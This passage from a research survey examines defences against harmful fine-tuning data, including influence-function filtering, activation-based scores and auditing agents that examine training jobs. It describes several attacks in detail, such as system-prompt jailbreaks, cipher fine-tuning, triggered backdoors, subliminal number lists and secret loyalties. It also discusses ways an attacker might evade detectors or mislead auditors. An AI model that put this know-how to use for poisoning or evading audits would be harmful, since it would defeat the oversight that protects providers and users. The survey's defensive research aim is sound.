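|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | (1, −2) | −1 | −1.83 | −4 |

B has four times as much influence as A, even though the inner product ranks A as the most dangerous example. This is because A only moves the first parameter, which the rest of the data strongly constrains. All three scores rank C last because training on it makes the harmful answer less likely.

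### Subtracting closeness to safe answers

The last column follows a rule that He, Xia and Henderson (2024) proposed in *What is in Your Safe Data?*:

score(*z*) = *g*(*z*) · *ḡ*(harmful) − *g*(*z*) · *ḡ*(safe)

The first *ḡ* is the average gradient for ten harmful requests with harmful answers, and the second is the average for the same requests with safe answers. Example A scores zero because it moves the model toward both kinds of answer equally, perhaps by teaching it to write fluent English. He and colleagues also scaled all gradients to the same magnitude, because raw gradients favoured short examples. They used only the first ten tokens of each response, which usually show whether the model is refusing.

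To test the rule, they took two public instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, and removed any examples containing harmful keywords. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, on 100 examples at a time and gave it 520 harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, the model complied with none of them. The table shows how often it complied fully afterwards, averaged over five runs.

| How the 100 examples were chosen | Alpaca | Dolly |
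|---|---|---|
| At random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Highest harmful-minus-safe score | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Lowest harmful-minus-safe score | 3.8% | 17.5% |
| Highest score, harmful part only | 46.6% | 4.9% |
| Lowest score, harmful part only | 53.1% | 47.9% |
| Most similar activations to harmful examples | 71.0% | 31.8% |

For comparison, 100 openly harmful examples produced a rate of 65.8%, so the highest-scoring harmless-looking examples were about as damaging, even though they contained nothing a moderation classifier would flag.

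Subtracting the safe part was essential. Without it, the examples expected to be safest did more damage than those expected to be most dangerous, and nearly ten times as much on the Dolly dataset.

The study's best-known result, a rise from 13% to 71%, came from comparing activations, although Reddy and colleagues and others attribute it to gradients. Gradients were more consistent across datasets. On a set of school maths problems, ranking by activations reversed the expected order. The 100 examples ranked most dangerous led to a rate of 18.3%, while the 100 ranked safest led to 47.3%.

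Many of the selected examples were lists or maths questions. Random maths questions from Alpaca raised the rate to 56.3%, and random lists to 39.4%. He and colleagues suggest that such examples may teach the model to begin its answers with something other than a refusal. A developer who removed every high-scoring example would therefore also remove many useful maths examples.

### Scoring a million examples

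A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. Even with a model of 600 million parameters, the gradients for a million examples would fill about 600 trillion entries. Reddy and colleagues designed SimpleLoRIF to make this manageable:

1. Run each example through a small model, and compute gradients only for the last four of its transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up the network.
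2. Compress the gradient of each layer into a 32-by-32 table using fixed random matrices, which roughly preserve inner products.
3. Replace each table with the two lists of 32 numbers whose product comes closest to it. This leaves 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.
4. Compare two examples by multiplying the inner products of their matching lists and adding up the results over all layers.

Processing all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public post-training dataset, took 61 minutes on eight H100 chips with a 600-million-parameter version of Qwen3.

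SimpleLoRIF leaves out the Hessian. Reddy and colleagues argue that they don't need exact influence estimates because they only need to rank examples. Omitting the Hessian can also change the ranking, as examples A and B show, but this may matter little in practice. In tests on three sets of bad advice, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) found EK-FAC only slightly better than plain gradient similarity.

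Reddy and colleagues first tested SimpleLoRIF on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on insecure code. They used a Qwen model and a Mistral model that others had already fine-tuned on such code. They collected clearly misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming, then measured how closely the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure programming examples matched the gradients of those answers.

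| Model computing the gradients | AUC before fine-tuning on insecure code | AUC afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |

The Mistral result shows that gradients can link insecure code to misaligned answers that share no words or topics with it. The link is weak on Qwen, where an insecure example outscores a secure one only 60% of the time. Before fine-tuning, the method performed close to chance on both models, and below chance on Mistral. A developer could therefore have used it to investigate a misaligned model, but not to screen the code before training.

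### What filtering Tulu 3 achieved

The second test did screen data before training. Reddy and colleagues scored every example in Tulu 3 by its similarity to 43,469 unsafe responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset of safety preferences. They removed the top 20%, about 188,000 examples, and called the remaining data SafeTulu. They trained four models on it and attacked them with GCG, an automated method that searches for characters to append to a harmful request. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

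| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| 20% removed by a language-model reviewer | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| 20% removed by the rule of He and colleagues | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

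Reddy and colleagues summarise this as a reduction of "up to 22%". That is the relative reduction for the Qwen model, whose rate fell by 10.7 percentage points. The reviewer lowered the same rate by only 0.4 points. The largest model had a bigger relative reduction, 40%, but its starting rate was low, and removing random examples produced nearly half of that reduction.

SafeTulu also had the lowest rates under a second attack, which leads the model toward a harmful request over several turns of conversation. Its rates were 3 to 7 points lower than the full dataset's. Scores on general knowledge, programming and maths stayed about the same.

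The comparison with the reviewer depends on how much data the developer removes. On the Llama 1B model, the reviewer worked best when 10% of the data was removed, lowering the GCG rate to 35.0%, compared with 33.7% for the gradient method. That gap is within the variation between runs. Beyond 10%, the reviewer's choices made the model easier to attack, while the gradient method kept improving up to 20%. At 40%, both did worse than at their best. The gradient method has an advantage, but comparing the two only at 20% exaggerates it. The reviewer was also a small model, Qwen 3 8B, and was asked about visibly unsafe content.

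Filtering by gradient scores removed 39.4% and 41.0% of two Tulu 3 subsets made up largely of jailbreak prompts and refusals, about twice the overall rate. The reviewer removed 32.8% and 44.3% of the same subsets. One deleted example was a one-line refusal of a request about illegal pornography. The trained models still became harder to attack, so the deleted refusals either mattered little or mattered less than the harmful influences removed with them.

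In the rest of the dataset, the gradient method removed 7.9%, 17.2% and 19.4% of three similar-looking maths subsets, while the reviewer removed between 15.4% and 15.6% of each. In one of these subsets, the deleted examples were 1.7 times as likely to contain a failed attempt to run code. Reddy and colleagues suspect that direct answers reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but stress that they have found only a correlation. Length alone does not explain the pattern, since the deleted examples were clearly shorter in only six of the eleven major subsets.

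### Retraining as a check on the scores

An influence score is a prediction of what would happen if the developer changed the data and trained again. Paulo and colleagues, at the research organisation EleutherAI, tested such predictions directly. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and asked it 44 unrelated questions, ten times each. A language model judged about 45% of the answers misaligned.

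They used those answers to compute the influence scores. Answers worse than average for their question counted in the opposite direction from better ones. This cancels out features common to all answers, as subtracting the safe part does in the rule of He and colleagues. They then removed a fifth of the data and retrained the model, repeating each experiment 12 times.

| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
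|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | little change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

WildGuard, a moderation classifier, labelled all the bad advice as unsafe, so the researchers ranked the examples by its confidence. In this test its ranking was much less useful than the influence scores, but it did better when the researchers trained only on a small selected part of the data. Both methods then identified examples that produced more misalignment than a random selection. A harmfulness score can therefore help identify such examples without access to the model being trained.

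The 5-point improvement is small because all the training examples were bad advice, and even the least influential ones did some harm. A model trained on one selected 5% of the data still gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while a model trained on a different 5% did so 60% of the time. The team also divided the data into ten equal groups by score. Training on the most influential group led to a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than training on a random group, and training on the least influential group led to a rate about 20 points lower. The scores are therefore informative across the whole dataset, not only at its extremes.

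Paulo and colleagues could not explain what made some advice more influential. Clearly wrong and overconfident advice tended to have higher influence scores, but filtering by those qualities worked less well than filtering by score.

### Using activations instead of gradients

Because influence functions start from particular answers, they can select training data that merely shares the same vocabulary. In an example from Kowal and colleagues, a model recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. The influence function traced this answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Their alternative, Concept Influence, replaces the answer's loss with the strength of a concept. The concept is a direction *v* in the model's activations, such as one associated with malice, and its strength is the inner product of *v* with the activations. For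 the same answer, this method selected data about crime, oppression and conspiracy theories.

Concept Influence still needs gradients and the Hessian. Kowal and colleagues show that two cheaper scores approximate it. One comes from earlier research on persona vectors, which are directions that correspond to character traits:

score = *v* · [*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′)]

Here *a* is the model's activations, *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer in the training data, and *y*′ is what the model would have answered without training. If the two answers are equally malicious, the score is zero, since training on the example should not make the model more malicious. The score that takes the least compute, called the vector filter, leaves out *y*′, so the model doesn't have to generate an answer to every prompt.

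| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Difference from the model's own answer | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |

At these speeds, scoring a dataset the size of Tulu 3 would take about 15 hours with the vector filter and about 13 days with an influence function, plus the time to compute the inverse Hessian.

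The researchers tested all four methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with datasets that were half benign and half misaligned. Concept Influence reduced malice more than ordinary influence functions did on all four Qwen datasets, which covered opinions, medical advice, insecure code and maths mistakes. The two scores that need little compute did well on medical advice and opinions, where the training examples resembled the behaviour being traced. On the maths mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all.

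The vector filter did best on OpenAssistant, a real dataset of conversations with few toxic examples. Training Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and a malice score of 0.8. Both malice scores are low, so the more striking finding is that the model followed instructions as well without the other 95% of the data.

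Other researchers look for a direction in the model's activations that represents compliance. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3 8B could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones after benign fine-tuning, but had become more likely to comply with both. They compute the compliance direction by subtracting the average activations for refusals from the average for harmful answers to the same prompts. They then score each training example by how far it would shift the model in that direction.

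The direction is clearer in some layers than in others. Zhang and colleagues choose the layer with a ratio:

layer score = (variance between the two groups) / (variance between them + variance within them)

Both variances are measured along the compliance direction. A layer scores near 1 if the harmful answers and the refusals form two tight, well-separated groups, and near 0 if they overlap. In tests on Alpaca and Dolly with three models, the method separated high-risk from low-risk examples. Open-ended questions with long answers tended to be riskier.

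*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) chooses the layer by experiment. It scales a layer's weights up or down and counts how often the model then refuses 110 harmless instructions that sound dangerous, such as a request for ways to "kill time". It then compares each training example with safe and unsafe references, using activations from the layer that changes refusals the most. Zhang and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation, and that gradient methods suffer from noise.

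### Finding examples that someone planted

Most of these studies measured how safe a model became after filtering, not how many planted examples the filter caught. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured detection directly in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, using data that included refusals. They built two datasets by adding unsafe examples, 97 in one and 65 in the other, to 41,573 ordinary conversations. For each dataset, they also added about as many harmful requests with safe responses as there were unsafe examples. The unsafe examples made up about 0.2% of the data, although the paper puts the share below 0.025%.

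One method uses a moderation classifier, Llama Guard 3, to pick out suspicious examples, fewer than 200 in every experiment, which people then check. It then ranks the whole dataset by gradient similarity to the confirmed unsafe examples. Starting instead from a model's harmful answers worked less well, because a long answer consists mostly of ordinary wording that obscures the unsafe part.

Pan and colleagues report that their method improves on earlier detectors by up to 7.5% on a measure that combines precision and detection rate. The method still needs the classifier to find the first few examples. With poison like the disguised set in the Llama Guard test, where the classifier caught 7 of 100, those few might be enough to find the rest, since He and colleagues needed only ten harmful examples. But the classifier would find no starting examples if the poison looked entirely harmless.

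*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes a similar comparison. In one setting, removing the 30 training examples that a gradient method ranked as most unsafe improved the retrained model more than removing the 30 that WildGuard chose.

Li (2025), in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, tried to avoid the need for known examples by reversing the meaning of the test sentences, for instance by negating them. A clean training example that makes the model rate a pleasant sentence as positive should have the opposite effect on the negated sentence. A poisoned example that ties a trigger to a positive rating should have the same effect on both sentences, because the trigger is still there.

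Using a single way of reversing sentences, the detector flagged 653 examples, of which 23 were poisoned, a precision of 3.5% on data that was about 2% poisoned. Li had also chosen the test sentences with the most trigger words, which a developer who didn't know about the attack could not do.

Combining six transformations worked far better. On 1,000 examples with 3.3% poisoned, one way of combining them found all the poisoned examples with 66% precision, and another found 91% with no false alarms. The first result implies the detector flagged about 17 of 967 clean examples. At that rate, precision would fall to about 12% if 250 of 100,000 examples were poisoned. The detector's calculation also took up to four hours for 1,000 examples on a very small model.

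In a second experiment, on maths problems with 1% of the data poisoned, only 15 of the 100 most suspicious examples were poisoned. Removing those 100 still eliminated the planted answer, although most of the poison must have remained in the data. The result comes from one small model with one trigger.

None of Li's tests used safety data, and the idea may be difficult to apply to such data because a harmful request, unlike a sentence with positive sentiment, has no obvious opposite. A negated version may be harmless, meaningless or still harmful.

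Kowal and colleagues also found planted examples without knowing the trigger, in a toy model trained on children's stories. They compared the model's internal features before and after it learned a backdoor and selected the new ones. Ranking the training data by those features gave an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.946, where 1.0 is perfect. The model had only 33 million parameters, its planted behaviour was conspicuous, and the method needed clean data for comparison.

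### Choosing what to look for

Apart from these two experiments, every method here requires the developer to specify the unwanted behaviour, using harmful answers, confirmed bad examples or a direction in the model's activations. A search for data that encourages harmful compliance would probably miss poison that makes a model favour one company or refuse harmless questions. Reddy and colleagues tested only general harmfulness, with a single set of unsafe responses.

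The developer still has to think of each behaviour to search for, but SimpleLoRIF can search for several with fairly little extra computation. Its compressed gradients can be stored and compared with a new set of unwanted answers, for example flattering ones, without processing the training data again. A language-model reviewer has to reread the dataset for each new description of a behaviour.

The choice of model matters as well, because a developer may want to compute scores on a small model and train a larger one. The evidence on this is mixed:

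| Study | Scores from | Used on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Selected examples raised harmful compliance to 43.3%, random ones to 25.9% |
| Reddy and colleagues, SafeTulu | Qwen 3 0.6B | Llama and Olmo | Lower attack success on all of them |
| Reddy and colleagues, insecure code | Mistral | Misaligned answers from Qwen | AUC 0.832, compared with 0.865 on its own answers |
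| Reddy and colleagues, insecure code | Qwen | Misaligned answers from Mistral | AUC 0.247, compared with 0.604 on its own answers |
| Paulo and colleagues | Qwen and Llama | OLMo 3 7B | Some effect, but less than with OLMo's own scores |

An AUC of 0.247 is far below chance, so a developer who trusted those scores would have removed mostly secure code. Reddy and colleagues suggest that general compliance is similar across models, while the path from insecure code to misaligned answers depends more on the particular model. Paulo and colleagues' results support this. On automotive advice, most models' scores correlated with one another at 0.3 to 0.6, but on career and educational advice some correlations were negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. A second method called *DataShield* (2026) tries to reduce this dependence on the particular model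 by combining safe and unsafe directions from several models, and it reduced attack success on a range of other models.

### Influential data and planted data

Reddy and colleagues removed 188,000 examples from Tulu 3, none of them planted. If an attacker had added 250 poisoned examples and the filter had caught them all, they would have made up 0.13% of what it removed. A developer who can spare a fifth of the data might accept losing so many other examples, but the filter would not help them identify a supplier of poisoned data.

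Paulo and colleagues mixed equal amounts of good and bad advice and tested how well WildGuard and influence scores could each tell them apart. WildGuard was almost perfect, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for influence scores. Yet filtering by influence changed the model's misalignment at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. Some bad advice does little damage, so a detector can be less accurate at identifying bad advice and still remove the examples that cause misalignment.

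Gradient scores also treat each example's effect as separate from the others, so they can't capture interactions between kinds of examples, as Paulo and colleagues acknowledge. This is a serious gap because in experiments by Clarke and colleagues, poisoned number lists had no visible effect until the researchers added clean lists. The model trained on the poisoned lists alone never answered in German, and a score computed on those lists alone could be low for the same reason. Scores from a model trained on the full mixture might reveal more, but that model would already have the backdoor.

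An attacker who knows about the method may also be able to evade it. Pan and colleagues warn that influence scores can be manipulated. The filtering studies described here used data that was either natural or built without regard to gradient detectors, so they provide little evidence of how well filtering would work against an attacker who tries to keep the scores low.

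## Can an auditing agent that sees both the data and the model do better?

The detectors described so far score or sort training examples, whereas an auditing agent judges a whole training job. The agent is a language model with tools that investigates a dataset and the model trained on it, then gives a risk score. In the main test, an agent with every tool caught harmful jobs in 56.2% of its audits at a false positive rate of 1%. It caught 23.1% when it could only read the data, and 1.4% when it could only question the models. The 56.2% figure is fragile because the false positive rate behind it is based on a single false alarm.

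### Judging a job before release

Companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI offer fine-tuning services, in which they train a copy of their model on a customer's dataset. A malicious customer may want a copy that answers harmful requests the original would refuse. The company can examine the dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned copy before releasing the copy.

Like Microsoft, OpenAI blocks finished models that give too many harmful answers. It applies this limit to each of the 13 safety categories listed in its customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*. Such a test can miss a model that misbehaves only when the user phrases a request in a particular way. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*, argue that checking training data for individual harmful examples can't be enough either, because an attacker can build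 a dataset in which each example is harmless.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave a language model access to everything a fine-tuning provider has, including the training data and the fine-tuned model. They built on an earlier agent from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. Every model in that test had something to find. Most of the models a provider's agent examines come from honest customers, so false alarms matter. However, the provider's agent can also compare the fine-tuned model with the original.

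The agent has six tools:

- reading training examples one at a time
- requesting a summary of the whole dataset, for which a smaller model reads 100 examples at a time and copies out any that look suspicious
- putting the same question to the original and the fine-tuned model
- running a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, which returns the share that a model answers harmfully
- running an adapted version of the benchmark, with a chosen system prompt or with every request rewritten in a chosen way
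- running Python code

The agent uses its tools in any order until it has enough evidence, then writes a report with a risk score from 0 to 10, where 9 and 10 are for severe and systematic safety failures. The provider picks a cut-off and holds back any model that scores at or above it. The agent's instructions do not mention particular attacks, so it is not an informed detector.

An audit using only the example reader and the question tool took about 24 steps and cost around $1, while the fine-tuning itself cost $120 on average. Egler and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. Safeguards on the stronger Opus 4 made it refuse to work with some of the material.

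### The thirteen test jobs

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's own service. Eight of the jobs copied published attacks:

- two jailbreaks that work only with a particular system prompt
- one of those jailbreaks again, as 1% of an otherwise ordinary dataset
- two ciphers, one of them disguised as ordinary English
- insecure code, with and without a trigger
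- number lists written by a misaligned model, a case of subliminal learning

The other five were benign. Two used general instruction data, and the other three used Kashmiri texts, links between proteins and diseases, and insecure code written for teaching, respectively.

Ordinary moderation did not help identify the harmful datasets. OpenAI's moderation model flagged nothing in most of them, but it flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer, a public dataset used as one of the benign jobs and as the ordinary part of the 1% mixture. None of the examples it flagged in the mixture were poisoned.

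For each set of tools, the agent audited every job 20 times, which makes 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of benign ones. The detection rate is the share of harmful-job audits that reached the cut-off. The table shows this rate at three false positive rates, along with the AUC.

| Tools | At 0% | At 1% | At 5% | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
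| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Reading examples | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Reading and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Reading, questions, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Reading, questions, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Reading, questions, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Reading, questions, adapted benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
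| All of these and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

An agent that could only question the models did barely better than chance, which is 5% in the third column. Reading examples was the most useful single tool by AUC.

### How the data tells the agent what to ask

Egler and colleagues published one sample report per job, and these reports show why the data matters so much. In most of them, the agent measured how often the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to the benchmark's ordinary requests. For six of the harmful jobs, it also ran the benchmark in a form suggested by the training data, for instance with a system prompt it had found there.

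| Job | Ordinary requests | Requests adapted to the data | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | | | |
| System-prompt jailbreak A | 10.0% | 84.0% | 9 |
| System-prompt jailbreak B | 0.7% | 31.3% | 9 |
| Jailbreak A as 1% of the data | 2.3% | 51.0% | 9 |
| Simple cipher | – | 48.7% | 9 |
| Disguised cipher | 14.3% | 34.7% | 9 |
| Insecure code with a trigger | 6.3% | 40.3% | 9 |
| Insecure code | 11% | – | 8 |
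| Number lists | 4.3% | – | 6 |
| **Benign** | | | |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 7.3% | – | 2 |
| General instructions (HelpSteer) | 2.3% | – | 3 |
| Kashmiri texts | 7% | – | 4 |
| Proteins and diseases | 7.3% | – | 6 |
| Insecure code for teaching | 1.7% | – | 6 |

On ordinary requests, the poisoned and benign models have overlapping rates of harmful answers. The model with jailbreak B gave fewer harmful answers than any of the benign models, so a provider that ran only a standard safety test would have released it. Once the agent knew which system prompt to add, it got harmful answers from this model 31.3% of the time.

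The original model serves as a control, because a system prompt might jailbreak the model even without fine-tuning. When the agent tried the prompt from the 1% mixture on the original GPT-4.1, 5.3% of the answers were harmful, compared with 51.0% after fine-tuning, so most of the harmful answers were due to the training.

In one cipher audit, the agent read three examples, worked out the code, and sent an encoded request for bomb-making instructions to both the original model and the fine-tuned one. The request confused the original model, but the fine-tuned model replied in code, and the agent decoded a harmful answer. Working out the code let the agent test for behaviour that no plain-language question would have revealed.

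Testing the finished model has another advantage over scoring examples. It can reveal poison that works only when combined with clean data, like Clarke and colleagues' number lists, because the agent questions a model trained on the whole mixture. But the agent would still have to think of the right trigger.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, offer separate evidence that access to the data matters. They trained Qwen2.5 models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only with users who already held extreme views. Auditors who could only question the models detected this in 0% of trials without the politician's name, even if they knew when the behaviour appears. With the name, the best technique reached 17% on one model. By contrast, a small reviewer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, picked out poisoned conversations from samples of the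 training data even when only 3.125% of the data was poisoned, although its precision fell as the poison became rarer. This poison openly encouraged violence, so it was much easier to recognise than a list of numbers.

### Why more tools did not always help

The rates in the results table do not rise steadily from top to bottom, as they would if every tool added information and the agent used it well. Adding questions to example reading lowered the AUC from 0.849 to 0.788, and the full set of tools has a lower AUC than reading alone.

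Part of the reason is that an agent with more tools also finds more problems in benign models. Egler and colleagues found that extra tools made the scores of harmful jobs higher and more consistent, but also raised the scores of some benign jobs. Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens a model's refusals a little, and an agent that can tailor its questions is good at finding where they have weakened.

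Agents can also use tools poorly. The one in this study sometimes ran Python only to pick random line numbers or to write down its thoughts as comments. Anthropic's *AuditBench* compared 13 sets of tools on 56 models spanning 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Tools that produced accurate evidence on their own often failed to improve the agent's results, because the agent underused them, could not separate signal from noise, or did not turn the evidence into a correct hypothesis.

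The summary tool had a clearer benefit. The 1% mixture contained 10 poisoned examples among 1,000. An agent that reads 20 examples at random has an 18% chance of seeing any of them, while the summary covers every example. Egler and colleagues credit the summary with catching this job, which the agent otherwise missed. Nobody has shown that the summary would work as well for 250 poisoned examples in 100,000, where most chunks would contain none.

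### How firm is the 56.2%?

Egler and colleagues' false positive rate of 1%, at a cut-off of 9, means one false alarm in 100 benign audits. Their percentages imply that, with all tools, 90 of the 160 harmful audits reached the cut-off, 80 with a score of 9 and 10 with a score of 10. The one false alarm also scored 9.

The first two columns of the table differ because of that one audit. If it had scored 8, the detection rate with no false positives would have been 56.2% instead of 6.2%. If two more benign audits had scored 9, a cut-off of 9 would have had a false positive rate of 3%. A provider that allowed at most 1% would then have had to use a cut-off of 10, with a detection rate of 6.2%.

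The same fragility could explain why the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate is 4.2% without Python and 56.2% with it, even though the two sets of tools have the same AUC and nearly the same detection rate at 5%. Since 4.2% of 160 audits is not a whole number, the figure is probably an interpolation between two cut-offs. A few benign audits with top scores could have produced the whole difference, so it is not good evidence that Python helps.

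The 100 benign audits cover only five jobs, so they are not independent. If they were, one false alarm would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.03% to 5.4%. But even if the agent had cleared all five jobs every time, up to 45% of other benign jobs could be of a kind that it regularly flags. At 45%, a random sample of five jobs would include none of that kind 5% of the time. For comparison, *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) measured false alarms on 320 separately trained clean models, using a reviewer that sees no training data.

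The 56.2% figure is somewhat optimistic because it is the best of nine results on the same thirteen jobs. But Egler and colleagues deliberately included difficult benign jobs, so the false positive rate on ordinary customers might be lower.

The 5% columns are steadier because they rest on five false alarms. In them, the four sets of tools that combine reading and questions with a benchmark detect 57.6% to 60.1%, compared with 43.1% for reading alone. A gain of about 15 points is the more believable estimate of what access to the models adds.

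Suppose a provider handles 10,000 jobs, 10 of them malicious, and the agent's 56.2% detection rate and 1% false positive rate hold. The agent would flag five or six of the malicious jobs and about 100 benign ones, a precision of 5%. That is low, but reviewers would have only about 105 reports to read, each with its evidence attached. The agent judges the job as a whole, so a developer who wanted to repair the dataset would still have to find the poisoned examples, although the report often quotes some of them.

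### Which attacks it caught

With all tools and a cut-off of 9, the agent caught each of the eight attacks at least once in its 20 attempts. It did worst on the number lists. The disguised cipher was harder than the simple one because decoding it requires tracking word order over a long text.

Both system-prompt jailbreaks left a pattern that the agent could describe in its report, and the insecure code with a trigger received some of the highest average scores. Egler and colleagues suspect that the last result overstates the agent's ability. Claude Sonnet 4's training data probably included discussion of "sleeper agents", the researchers' term for models with such backdoors. The trigger was also easy to spot because it appeared in about half of the 12,000 examples.

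The sample report on the number lists shows that these scores can be misleading. The fine-tuned model answered 4.3% of the harmful requests harmfully, less than the original model's 5.3%, yet the agent still reported significant changes in behaviour and gave a score of 6. When the agent did catch this attack, it had often guessed that the instruction to reply only with numbers was a jailbreak, and had used similar wording to get harmful answers. That is close to how the behaviour is actually elicited, but it doesn't explain what was wrong with the data.

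Lowering the cut-off would not solve the problem. In the sample reports, a cut-off of 8 would also flag the insecure code and no benign jobs, but a cut-off of 6 would flag the number lists along with two benign jobs.

### Errors on benign jobs

Some of the agent's high scores for benign jobs had a reasonable basis. The model trained on Kashmiri texts sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests in Kashmiri, although its answers were mostly incoherent. After training on Alpaca, GPT-4.1 answered a request for ways to destroy property when the agent disguised it with a simple letter substitution. The original model had decoded the same request and refused.

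Whether these are false positives depends on whether the provider is looking for attackers or only wants to release safe models. Egler and colleagues treat this as a limit of their setup, because a strong enough agent can jailbreak almost any benign model.

Other scores were harder to justify. The agent gave the protein dataset high scores because it thought the data taught false medical information. The insecure code for teaching scored 6 in the sample report. Every example included a statement that the flaws were intentional and for legitimate use, but the agent found that the model also wrote unsafe code when nobody had asked for it.

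That job is the closest in the test to safety data, because it contains harmful-looking material for a good reason. None of the five benign jobs consisted of refusals, preference comparisons or jailbreak samples, so the false positive rate on safety data is unknown. An agent might do better than a filter on such data, because it can check whether a model trained on jailbreak samples has learned to refuse them. But it might do worse if it treats the samples themselves as evidence of an attack.

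### Repeated audits and attempts to mislead the agent

Scores for the same job varied from one audit to the next, partly because an agent can focus too much on a few examples. Egler and colleagues therefore tried a "super-agent", which reads the reports of ten separate audits, investigates further and gives a final score. They tested it only with tools for reading examples and asking questions.

| Agent | At 0% | At 1% | At 5% | AUC |
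|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Super-agent | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% | 0.843 |

This result is more convincing than the 56.2% because it barely changes across the three false positive rates. The super-agent seems to correct the occasional extreme score for a benign job. It costs at least ten times as much as a single audit, or more than $10 per job, which is still small next to the $120 for training. The researchers did not combine it with the full set of tools. They also tested it on the same five benign jobs, so it could still fail on a kind of job that those five do not represent.

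An attacker who expects an audit could plant text to distract the agent or persuade it that the data is harmless. The researchers tried to distract the agent and failed, but they think a sophisticated attacker might succeed. They also expect the agent to miss better-hidden codes and triggers based on a topic or meaning instead of a fixed phrase. The study therefore gives no detection rate for an attacker who has prepared for this agent.

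### Have the rates risen since 2025?

An auditing agent that sees both the data and the model can probably do better on some attacks, but no study has yet repeated the whole test with 2026 models. Egler and colleagues compared three earlier models as agents, which could read examples from the data and question the model under audit. At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Sonnet 4 detected 20.3% of attacks and OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6%. Qwen 2.5 72B raised few false alarms but could rarely get a harmful model to misbehave. Detection thus depended on the agent's skill, so there is some reason to expect current models to do better.

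The closest newer evidence concerns reading the data alone. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) tested five reviewers, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which flagged the same two types of system-prompt jailbreak in 98% to 100% of trials. However, the reviewers were told to look for hidden malicious intent, and the study gives no false positive rate, so these figures are not comparable with the 23.1% for reading the data in 2025. They flagged a newer kind of attack in at most 8% of trials, and four of the five never flagged it. Stronger models seem to recognise known patterns almost perfectly without being much better at recognising unfamiliar ones.

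Small-scale audits that include the model have also had some success in 2026. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. The saboteurs had not learned to hide their behaviour, and five models are too few to estimate a detection rate. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains an add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. In nine models with hidden ciphers, between 7% and 28% of the raw answers revealed the behaviour.

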